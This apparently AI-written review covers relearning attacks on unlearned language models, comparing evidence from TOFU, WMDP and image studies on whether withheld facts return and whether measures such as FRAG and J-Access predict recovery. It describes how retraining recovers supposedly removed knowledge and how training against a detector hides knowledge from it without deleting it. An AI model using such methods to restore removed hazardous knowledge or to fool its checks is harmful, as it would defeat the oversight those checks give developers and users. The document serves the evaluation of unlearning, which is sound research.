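The method works only if the shown facts don't help a model guess the withheld ones, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose the 100 novelists all come from different towns. A model that learns 80 birthplaces can then rule out those 80 towns for the remaining 20 novelists. If each question offers the correct town and three others chosen from the full list, ruling out towns this way will give the model a score of about 75% on average, even if it knows none of the withheld facts. Drawing each birthplace independently, so that towns can repeat, prevents this.

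The best control is to give the same relearning run to a model that was never trained on the facts. Deeb and Roger did this with the random birthdays, and the highest accuracy they got on the withheld ones was 31.2%. Guessing would give about 25%, and some of the difference is probably luck, because 31.2% was the best result of a search over settings. An unlearned model that reaches 80% on such a test has clearly retained some knowledge.

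Siddiqui and colleagues measured the same kind of leak in pictures. When the relearning run included some of the forgotten aeroplanes, the retrained model got slightly better at recognising the others, but it didn't improve when the forgotten pictures were atypical ones from all ten classes. The leak therefore depends on the classes as well as the individual pictures, so the evaluator has to compare the unlearned model with the retrained model after the same run.

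Nobody has a version of Llama 3 that never saw the facts it learned in pretraining, so the argument that the shown facts don't help with the withheld questions depends on how Deeb and Roger chose those facts. It would be surprising if leaks explained recovery rates of 88% or more on three such different datasets, especially on MMLU, where the shown and withheld questions come from different subjects. Evaluators could add a simple check by including invented facts among the withheld questions. The model can't have retained these, so if its accuracy on them rises above chance during the run, the questions or the options must contain clues.

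### When the model just gets better at answering

Relearning may also raise a model's score on withheld facts by helping it read the questions, follow the answer format or write coherent sentences. For example, after heavy unlearning, a model may answer "A" to every question, and a few steps of training on any multiple-choice exam would fix that.

Better answering skills can't supply an arbitrary birthplace, though. They only help the model use what it already knows. If they raise accuracy well above that of a model never exposed to the facts, the model had retained the knowledge, which is what the test is meant to detect. The objection is serious only when a model can score well without the knowledge, as it can on ROUGE, ratings of answer quality and questions that are easy to guess.

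Deeb and Roger's recovery rate deals with part of the problem by retraining the original model as well. Any benefit from practising the format then raises both models' scores. The recovery rate doesn't correct for damage that only the unlearned model had, so the evaluator should also track accuracy on retained facts in the same format.

The type of question can also change the result in the other direction. Hu and colleagues found that an RMU model relearned multiple-choice answers easily, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences with the forgotten information. Recognising an answer among four options takes less knowledge than producing it, and an evaluator who used only one of these tests would miss the difference.

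### Facts hidden one at a time

An unlearning method could suppress each fact separately. Training on 80 birthplaces would then restore those 80 and leave the other 20 suppressed, so the model would pass the test even though it still had all the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case with the random birthdays. They first trained the model on the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so the facts had to be stored in the first half. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second, which guaranteed that the facts were still in the weights. They also made the model keep other random birthdays, so it couldn't simply suppress every answer about a birthday. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the retain set was 82%. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the withheld ones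 back to 83%.

The experiment shows that the test can work even when a method has to distinguish between very similar facts. But the model in this experiment could have used one shared mechanism in its later layers for the whole forget set, so the result doesn't rule out a method that hides each fact in a different place. Deeb and Roger expect that their attack might fail against such a method.

Methods designed to resist fine-tuning may also be an obstacle. Deeb and Roger tested one, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. They searched widely over learning rates and numbers of epochs, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

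An evaluator can look for facts that were hidden individually by comparing how fast the unlearned model and a never-exposed model learn the shown facts. If the unlearned model learns these much faster but gains nothing on the withheld facts, it may have hidden each fact separately. The evaluator can then use the false-answer test from the previous section to check whether true answers are easier to learn than false ones. Without such a result, failing to recover withheld facts remains weak evidence that they were removed, while recovering them is strong evidence that they were retained.

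This kind of test doesn't work well for skills. Deeb and Roger point out that it would be hard to divide the ability to write code into two parts so that learning one doesn't help with the other. If a model learns one kind of loop and improves at another, the improvement could come from retained knowledge or from generalisation.

### The curve over withheld facts

An ordinary relearning curve usually rises until the model has learned the material, but a curve over withheld facts can rise and then fall. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate halved between steps 30 and 60. With longer training, the model began to imitate the answers in the relearning data. After 48 steps, when it was asked again for Al-Kuwaiti's other book, it gave a made-up title, *Promise by the River Algiers*, which was a variation on the one it had been shown.

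A hypothetical run shows how much an evaluator can miss by testing only at the end. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, shown facts | 25% | 48% | 70% | 80% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Unlearned model, withheld facts | 25% | 45% | 65% | 70% | 60% | 45% | 33% |
| Never-exposed model, shown facts | 25% | 27% | 32% | 45% | 70% | 92% | 100% |
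| Never-exposed model, withheld facts | 25% | 25% | 27% | 29% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

At step 8, the unlearned model is 41 points ahead of the never-exposed model on withheld facts. At step 64 it is only 3 points ahead, which could easily be chance. Its average lead, computed with the evenly spaced formula for recovery area but without rescaling, is 24 points. Unlike the lead at step 8, the average can't be inflated by choosing the step where the lead happens to be largest.

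The curves also show that little of the early recovery is new learning. By step 4, the unlearned model has gained 45 points on the shown facts and 40 on the withheld ones. Training on the answers therefore added only about 5 points, and almost all of the rest was already in the weights or came from better guessing. The never-exposed model gained 2 points on withheld facts, which suggests that guessing contributed very little.

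The evaluator also needs both curves to interpret a run in which the withheld facts don't return. If the model has learned the shown facts by the end, the run was at least strong enough to teach it something. If accuracy on the shown facts hasn't risen either, the run was too weak, and the evaluator has to repeat the test.

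## Whether a relearning curve predicts anything else

A relearning curve shows how one model behaved in one run, but evaluators usually want it to support a wider claim. If an unlearned model relearns slowly from 40 TOFU questions, they want to conclude that it would also relearn slowly from other text, that the same unlearning method would work on another model, and that the model won't recover a particular fact, such as Ilse Marrand's birthplace. They also need to know whether a slow curve still indicates that little knowledge remains when a developer has trained the model to produce one.

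All of these claims use the curve to predict something else, whereas most research on prediction in this area tries to predict the curve itself. Researchers measure something inside the unlearned model before any retraining, then check whether it predicts how the model relearns. A good prediction can let researchers skip a relearning run, but it doesn't show that the result of one run would hold in another.

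A direct test of a relearning curve's predictive value would measure the curve's early slope, its plateau and the point where it crosses a never-exposed model's curve. It would then use these features to forecast recovery in a different run, for methods and models that were not used to choose the features. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) all compare relearning across many unlearned models, and *UNO* and *TRIAGE* do so on a smaller scale. None of the five reports such a test, so their evidence on this question is indirect.

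### Other retraining data and settings

Chen and colleagues trained two Llama-3.2 models, of about 1 billion and 3 billion weights, to unlearn some of TOFU's authors. They then retrained each unlearned model for one pass through the retain set, the forget set, or both together. The table gives extraction strength for the larger model after it had unlearned 20 authors. Higher values mean the forgotten answers are easier to extract. Selective pruning switches off neurons that respond more to forgotten text than to retained text.

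| Unlearning method | Before | After retain set | After forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.810 |
| NPO | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.204 | 0.396 |
| Selective pruning | 0.217 | 0.341 | 0.456 | 0.507 |
| Gradient difference | 0.107 | 0.397 | 0.478 | 0.632 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.033 | 0.433 | 0.098 | 0.581 |
| Never exposed | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The RMU model looked the most robust of the five after retraining on the retain set, when it scored slightly below the never-exposed model, but after retraining on both sets it had recovered more than any other.

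The RMU model recovered only when the run was long and included forgotten questions, so an evaluator who tried the two sets separately would still have missed the recovery. The combined run included each forgotten question once, as the forget-set run did, and was only slightly longer than the retain-set run.

Spearman's rank correlation can measure how well one run predicts another. It is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when one reverses the other and around 0 when they are unrelated. When the five methods are ranked by their gains after the retain set and again by their gains after both sets, the correlation between the rankings is 0.8 for the smaller model but −0.1 for the larger one. Five methods are too few for a precise estimate, but an evaluator who assumed that the agreement on the smaller model would hold for the larger one would have been badly wrong.

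Chen and colleagues explain why an attack that trains only on retained text can fail. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input activation it multiplies. If that input is inactive on retained text, training on that text can't reverse any change that unlearning made to the weight. Once the attacker adds forgotten text, the input becomes active and training can reverse the change. A relearning curve may therefore be flat only because the relearning data didn't activate the inputs to the weights that unlearning changed.

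Small changes in the settings can have just as large an effect. In another set of runs on the smaller model, with both sets as training data, the RMU model reached 0.047 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.461 at 10⁻⁵. It recovered the least of three unlearned models at the lower rate and the most at the higher rate. The other two models used NPO and the team's own method, Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets weights to zero if they matter much more for forgotten text than for retained text.

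The team discards any setting in which all three models gained less than 0.10, because such a weak run doesn't test any of them. In all eight remaining settings, RMU recovers the most, then NPO, then FRP. So a run that brings back a lot of knowledge may predict how the methods rank in other strong runs, but a run that brings back almost nothing predicts very little. The eight settings are quite similar, though, since all of them train on both sets and seven use AdamW.

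Four of the eight are longer versions of the same run, and these come closest to testing whether the early part of a curve predicts the rest.

| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.461 | 0.649 | 0.792 | 0.936 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.137 | 0.200 | 0.255 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| FRP | 0.120 | 0.161 | 0.203 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| Never exposed | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.365 |

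The three methods ranked in the same order after one pass as after ten, although this would happen by chance one time in six. The early scores poorly predicted how much each model would eventually recover. After one pass, NPO and FRP both scored within 0.07 of the never-exposed model, and an evaluator who stopped there might have called them safe. Their curves steepened after the third pass, and by the tenth they scored about 0.4 above that model.

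### Predicting the run in advance

Chen and colleagues also tried to forecast recovery from the weights alone. For the weight *W*ᵢⱼ, which connects input *j* to output *i*, let *f*ⱼ and *r*ⱼ be the typical size of that input on forgotten and retained text. They define two measures of importance:

*F*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × *f*ⱼ / *r*ⱼ

*R*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × *r*ⱼ / *f*ⱼ

(A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) *F* is large for weights that matter more for forgotten text, and *R* for weights that matter more for retained text. If *D* holds the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the forget–retain alignment gap is

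FRAG = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*)

where cos is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers are large in the same places. A high FRAG means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forgotten text. By the gradient argument above, retraining on retained text should have trouble reversing such changes. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has forgotten text, so the team tested FRAG against the combined run.

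Across 30 unlearned models, the correlation between FRAG and the gain in extraction strength was −0.78, so models with a higher FRAG tended to recover less. The correlation was −0.74 across the 24 models that remained after excluding the FRP models, which the team had designed on the same principle as FRAG. Calculating FRAG took 25 seconds for the smaller model, while the shortest relearning run took about half an hour.

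Much of that correlation probably comes from the difference between pruning and the methods that retrain all the weights. The average FRAG of the two pruning methods was around a hundred or more times that of the other methods, and the pruned models generally recovered less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG barely distinguishes among the other methods. RMU had the highest average FRAG of that group on both models, which should have made it the most robust, but it recovered the most. FRAG could help a developer choose between pruning and fine-tuning, but it would have misled them about which fine-tuning method to use.

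The team also compared five ways of defining importance on the same 15 models. The correlations ranged from −0.92, for the definition in FRAG, to +0.57. The definition that does best in such a comparison tends to do worse on new data, so the −0.72 for the larger model may be a better guide to future performance.

*TRIAGE* instead averages the squared gradient for each weight over a collection of text to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions on that text are to the weight. It then calculates how much unlearning changed these sensitivities overall. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which fall into three groups, those with larger changes on WMDP text tended to gain more from relearning (rank correlation 0.65, *p* = 0.030).

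| State of the model | Methods | Change on WMDP text | Change on general text | Gain from relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | up to 0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed and still working | RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

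The accuracy a model lost in unlearning might predict its recovery just as well as the change in its sensitivities does. The models in the first group had lost almost no accuracy on the WMDP questions, so they had little to regain. The RMU model's sensitivities changed more than the Adaptive RMU model's (7.05% against 6.43%), but it recovered less (27.4 points against 30.2). It had also lost less of its original score (48.4% against 53.9%), so lost accuracy correctly predicts which model recovered more. To show that the change in sensitivities improves the prediction, researchers would have to check whether it still predicts recovery among models that lost similar amounts of accuracy.

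The collapsed models only seem resistant to relearning, and their flat curves might not hold in a different run. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, gradient ascent left the larger Llama model with a usefulness score of zero. Retraining on the retain set raised that score to 0.689, and the model's extraction strength for the forgotten answers rose from 0.033 to 0.433. The never-exposed model barely changed in the same run, so most of what came back must have survived the collapse.

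### Speed and extent

Song and colleagues studied the largest set of models. Their score, J-Access, measures whether forgotten names are still accessible inside a model. They ask a question that points to a forgotten author without giving the name, and record the model's activations in its middle and later layers. They then use a linear approximation of the remaining layers, called the Jacobian lens, to estimate which tokens those activations favour. The name counts as accessible if any part of it is among the top ten tokens at any layer they check. They leave out questions where the model gives the name in its answer, because ordinary tests already detect those cases.

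If *A* is the share of questions with an accessible name, then

J-Access = (*A* of unlearned model − *A* of never-exposed model) / (*A* of original model − *A* of never-exposed model)

A score of 0 means a model matches one that never saw the authors, and a score of 1 means it matches the original model. The team calculated the score for 398 publicly released models produced from TOFU with eight unlearning methods. The median score was 0.69, and names were more accessible in 85% of the models than in the model that never saw the authors.

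They then retrained a subset of these models, chosen to cover the methods and degrees of forgetting, on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They measured speed by the number of steps until the average probability of the correct answers reached half of the original model's. For extent, they counted an answer as revived if its ROUGE score rose from below half of the original model's to at least half. Excess revival is the share of revived answers minus the share for a never-exposed model after the same retraining.

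| What J-Access predicts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps to recover | −0.70 |
| Excess revival | +0.35 |
| Excess revival, adjusted for apparent forgetting and usefulness | +0.33 |
| Excess revival, comparing models from the same method | +0.45 |
| The same, with a score that also looks for words from the answers | +0.71 |
| Models that passed a standard forgetting test | +0.18 |

The squares of the first two correlations show that J-Access accounts for about 49% of the variation in the models' ranks for speed but only 12% for extent.

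The speed and extent of recovery are separate properties of a relearning curve, so a measurement can be related to one but not the other. For example, two models can recover at very different rates and still reach the same final level, and a score that perfectly tracked their rates would not predict that level.

The starting point may also make speed easier to predict. A model that still gives the forgotten answers a fairly high probability has less to relearn, and its names are probably more accessible too. The table gives an adjusted correlation only for revival, so some of the −0.70 could reflect how much knowledge was already visible before the run.

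The weaker result for extent is partly due to the words J-Access looks for. Its main version looks for authors' names, while the retraining test covers many other details about them. When Song and colleagues added words from the answers, the correlation within methods rose from 0.45 to 0.71, so extent is not inherently much harder to predict than speed. Subtracting the never-exposed model's revival doesn't explain the difference, because taking the same amount from every model leaves their ranks unchanged.

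The +0.18 correlation is the most relevant to a developer, because a model that fails a standard forgetting test would not be released as unlearned. Among models that passed, J-Access was a weak predictor of which would recover most. These models may also be more alike, which tends to lower a correlation.

These correlations use only the retrained subset of the 398 models. A correlation of 0.35 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.60 if the subset had 40 models, and about 0.17 to 0.51 if it had 100. These intervals are probably too narrow, because models produced by the same method with different settings are less independent than models from different methods. However, the correlation between J-Access and revival was positive within each of the eight methods, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times if there were no relationship.

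### Other datasets and models

The unlearned models in *UNO* resisted relearning on MNIST but not on CelebA, so a method's result on one dataset may not hold on another. The paper reports these results as ratios, but each comes from only 128 generated images, and the ratios are consistent with whole numbers of images.

| Increase in images of the forgotten class | MNIST (the digit 1) | CelebA (male faces) |
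|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 111 | 70 |
| Unlearned models | 0 and 29–35 | 93–107 |

The reversal is too large to come from the random choice of 128 images. But each figure comes from a single relearning run with 20 images, so a second run could change it. The zero is from gradient ascent, which had already ruined the model's ability to draw digits. The other MNIST methods differ by at most six images, which is too few to rank them.

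The datasets also differed in how high an unlearned model's ratio could go. On MNIST the limit was 128/111, or 1.15, because the retrained model learned the digit so readily. On CelebA it was 1.83. The CelebA model was also about 14 times as large, so the dataset may not be the only cause of the reversal.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for the point at which forgetting becomes permanent. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores performance to near its original level, and irreversible if performance stays low. They unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, and mathematics problems from Qwen-2.5-7B, with up to 100 deletion requests in a row. The table shows their results for gradient ascent, measured as accuracy on the forget set for Yi and on the GSM8K mathematics problems for Qwen.

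| Model | Learning rate for unlearning | Requests | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Yi-6B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 78.9% | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Yi-6B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

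All three Qwen models scored zero after unlearning, but one regained nearly all of its accuracy, so the score before relearning did not predict how much accuracy would return. A higher learning rate and more requests made permanent loss more likely for both Yi and Qwen, but the settings at which loss became permanent differed. With 100 requests at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Yi recovered fully and Qwen did not recover at all. The two models also had different tasks, so the difference may not be due to the models themselves.

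Irreversible forgetting in these experiments mostly means a broken model. When Yi failed to relearn the forget set after 100 requests at the higher rate, its accuracy on the retain set was also only 1.8%. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from useful irreversible forgetting, in which the model loses only the forget set, but none of their main results for Yi shows the useful kind.

In one study, models kept roughly the same internal activations when forgetting was reversible, while irreversible forgetting changed the activations across many layers. This difference might eventually help predict recovery. But the researchers drew the distinction partly from measurements taken after relearning, and they didn't test it as a forecast on new models.

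They also report that forgotten, retained and unrelated text restored the activations about equally well, which seems to contradict the RMU result from Chen and colleagues. The results may differ because the models were damaged in different ways. Almost any ordinary text might help repair a model that has lost its general abilities. The RMU model still worked well on everything except the forgotten material, so retained text had little to repair, and only forgotten text could reverse RMU's changes.

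A relearning curve for one score may not predict another score for the same model. After relearning, the Qwen model in the table's last row scored only 1.1% on GSM8K, but a membership inference attack could identify its training data almost as well as before unlearning, with an AUC of 97.6%, compared with 99.3% originally. A curve of the attack's AUC would therefore have shown almost complete recovery despite the low GSM8K score.

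Measurements that predict recovery on one dataset can also predict it poorly on another. Siddiqui and colleagues linked resistance in image classifiers to how far unlearning moves the weights. Chen and colleagues tested this distance on TOFU and found a correlation with recovery of only −0.36, or −0.10 when they excluded their own method. They also tested another measurement from Siddiqui and colleagues, which checks whether the loss rises along a straight line between the original and unlearned weights. It was zero for all 42 working models that weren't made with selective pruning, so it couldn't rank them.

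The evidence for FRAG and J-Access has a similar limitation, because both sets of correlations come from TOFU. The 398 models came from Dorna and colleagues' OpenUnlearning project, and Chen and colleagues used its software for their experiments. Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments would be. Models also learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results with random birthdays suggest that findings on such facts may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. Chen and colleagues did test a few models on WMDP and on a set of news articles, where FRP again did comparatively well, but they tested too few to estimate a correlation. A convincing test of any predictor would fix its formula on TOFU and then apply it to knowledge from pretraining, with unlearning methods that its designers hadn't tried.

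### Individual facts

The average over a whole forget set may not help a person who asks a company to delete their data, because they want to know about their own record. Song and colleagues tested whether measurements taken before the run could predict which individual answers came back. They scored each predictor by the area under its ROC curve, which measures how well it separated revived answers from suppressed ones. Guessing gives 0.5.

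| Measurement before relearning | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.582 |
| Best of six membership inference attacks | 0.579 |
| J-Access, including words from the answers | 0.555 |
| J-Access, with the direction of the prediction fixed in advance | 0.504 |

Adding J-Access to the other measurements improved the AUC for predicting which facts would return by only 0.0002, although J-Access had predicted a model's recovery speed fairly well.

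Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks one shared route to all the forgotten facts, so what happens during the run determines which return first. This explanation fits the recovery of withheld facts in Deeb and Roger's experiments, but Song and colleagues didn't test it directly.

TOFU may also make individual facts unusually hard to tell apart, because a model trains on all of TOFU's answers about equally often. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with lists of names, the model recovered pairs sooner if they had appeared more often. A forget set with both common and rare facts might therefore allow better predictions.

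A fact's relearning curve might be a better predictor than any measurement taken before relearning. An evaluator could relearn each fact on a separate copy of the model, as Zhou did, and check whether the facts that returned quickly did so again with different wording and a different seed. Zhou's savings stayed positive when facts with similar starting scores were compared, which suggests that relearning speed contains information that an ordinary test misses. But the savings are small and averaged over many facts, and a difference of less than one training step would be hard to detect reliably for a single fact.

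### After training against the test

If a low J-Access score goes with slow recovery, a developer might try to make a model more robust by lowering the score directly. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty on accessible names to the unlearning objective, at three strengths with three seeds each. Lee, Kim and Jo have a separate measure, deletion depth, for which they transplant activations between models to measure how much forgotten knowledge the models still carry. Higher values mean more thorough deletion.

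| Strength of the penalty | J-Access | Deletion depth | Usefulness | Share of answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.387 |

The penalty lowered J-Access as intended, but the share of answers recovered after relearning rose by more than a third. Deletion depth hardly changed. Training probably made the names undetectable by the lens without removing the knowledge, which is often easier for gradient descent than deleting it.

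The penalised models had also become less useful, so part of the increase may come from repairing general damage. Even then, the results would not be evidence that the penalty had removed any knowledge.

Low scores were more trustworthy in models that hadn't been trained against the score. One group of gradient-difference models had a J-Access of 0.09 and a revival rate of 0.025, while another had 0.62 and 0.800. The team chose these groups for their high and low deletion depth, so the results cover only the two extremes and don't show how well J-Access works for a typical model.

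Developers can also train a model to resist relearning, and its relearning curve is then weak evidence of how well it resists other attacks. TAR's resistance depended on which attacks its developers had simulated. Tran and Woo tried to lengthen the relearning convergence delay, but on Stable Diffusion they slightly shortened it. In both cases, the developers found the weakness by changing the run.

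A method designed around a predictor can still reduce recovery. Chen and colleagues built FRP on the principle behind FRAG, and when they compared versions of FRP and RMU with similar usefulness (around 0.45), FRP's extraction strength rose by 0.075 during relearning and RMU's by 0.228. One reason may be that FRP sets weights to zero by a fixed rule, so it has no training process that could produce a high score in some other way. A high FRAG for an FRP model is still no evidence of robustness, because FRP selects weights in much the same way as FRAG scores them. Robustness has to be tested by relearning, and in the longest run the FRP model reached 0.752, about twice the score of the never-exposed model.
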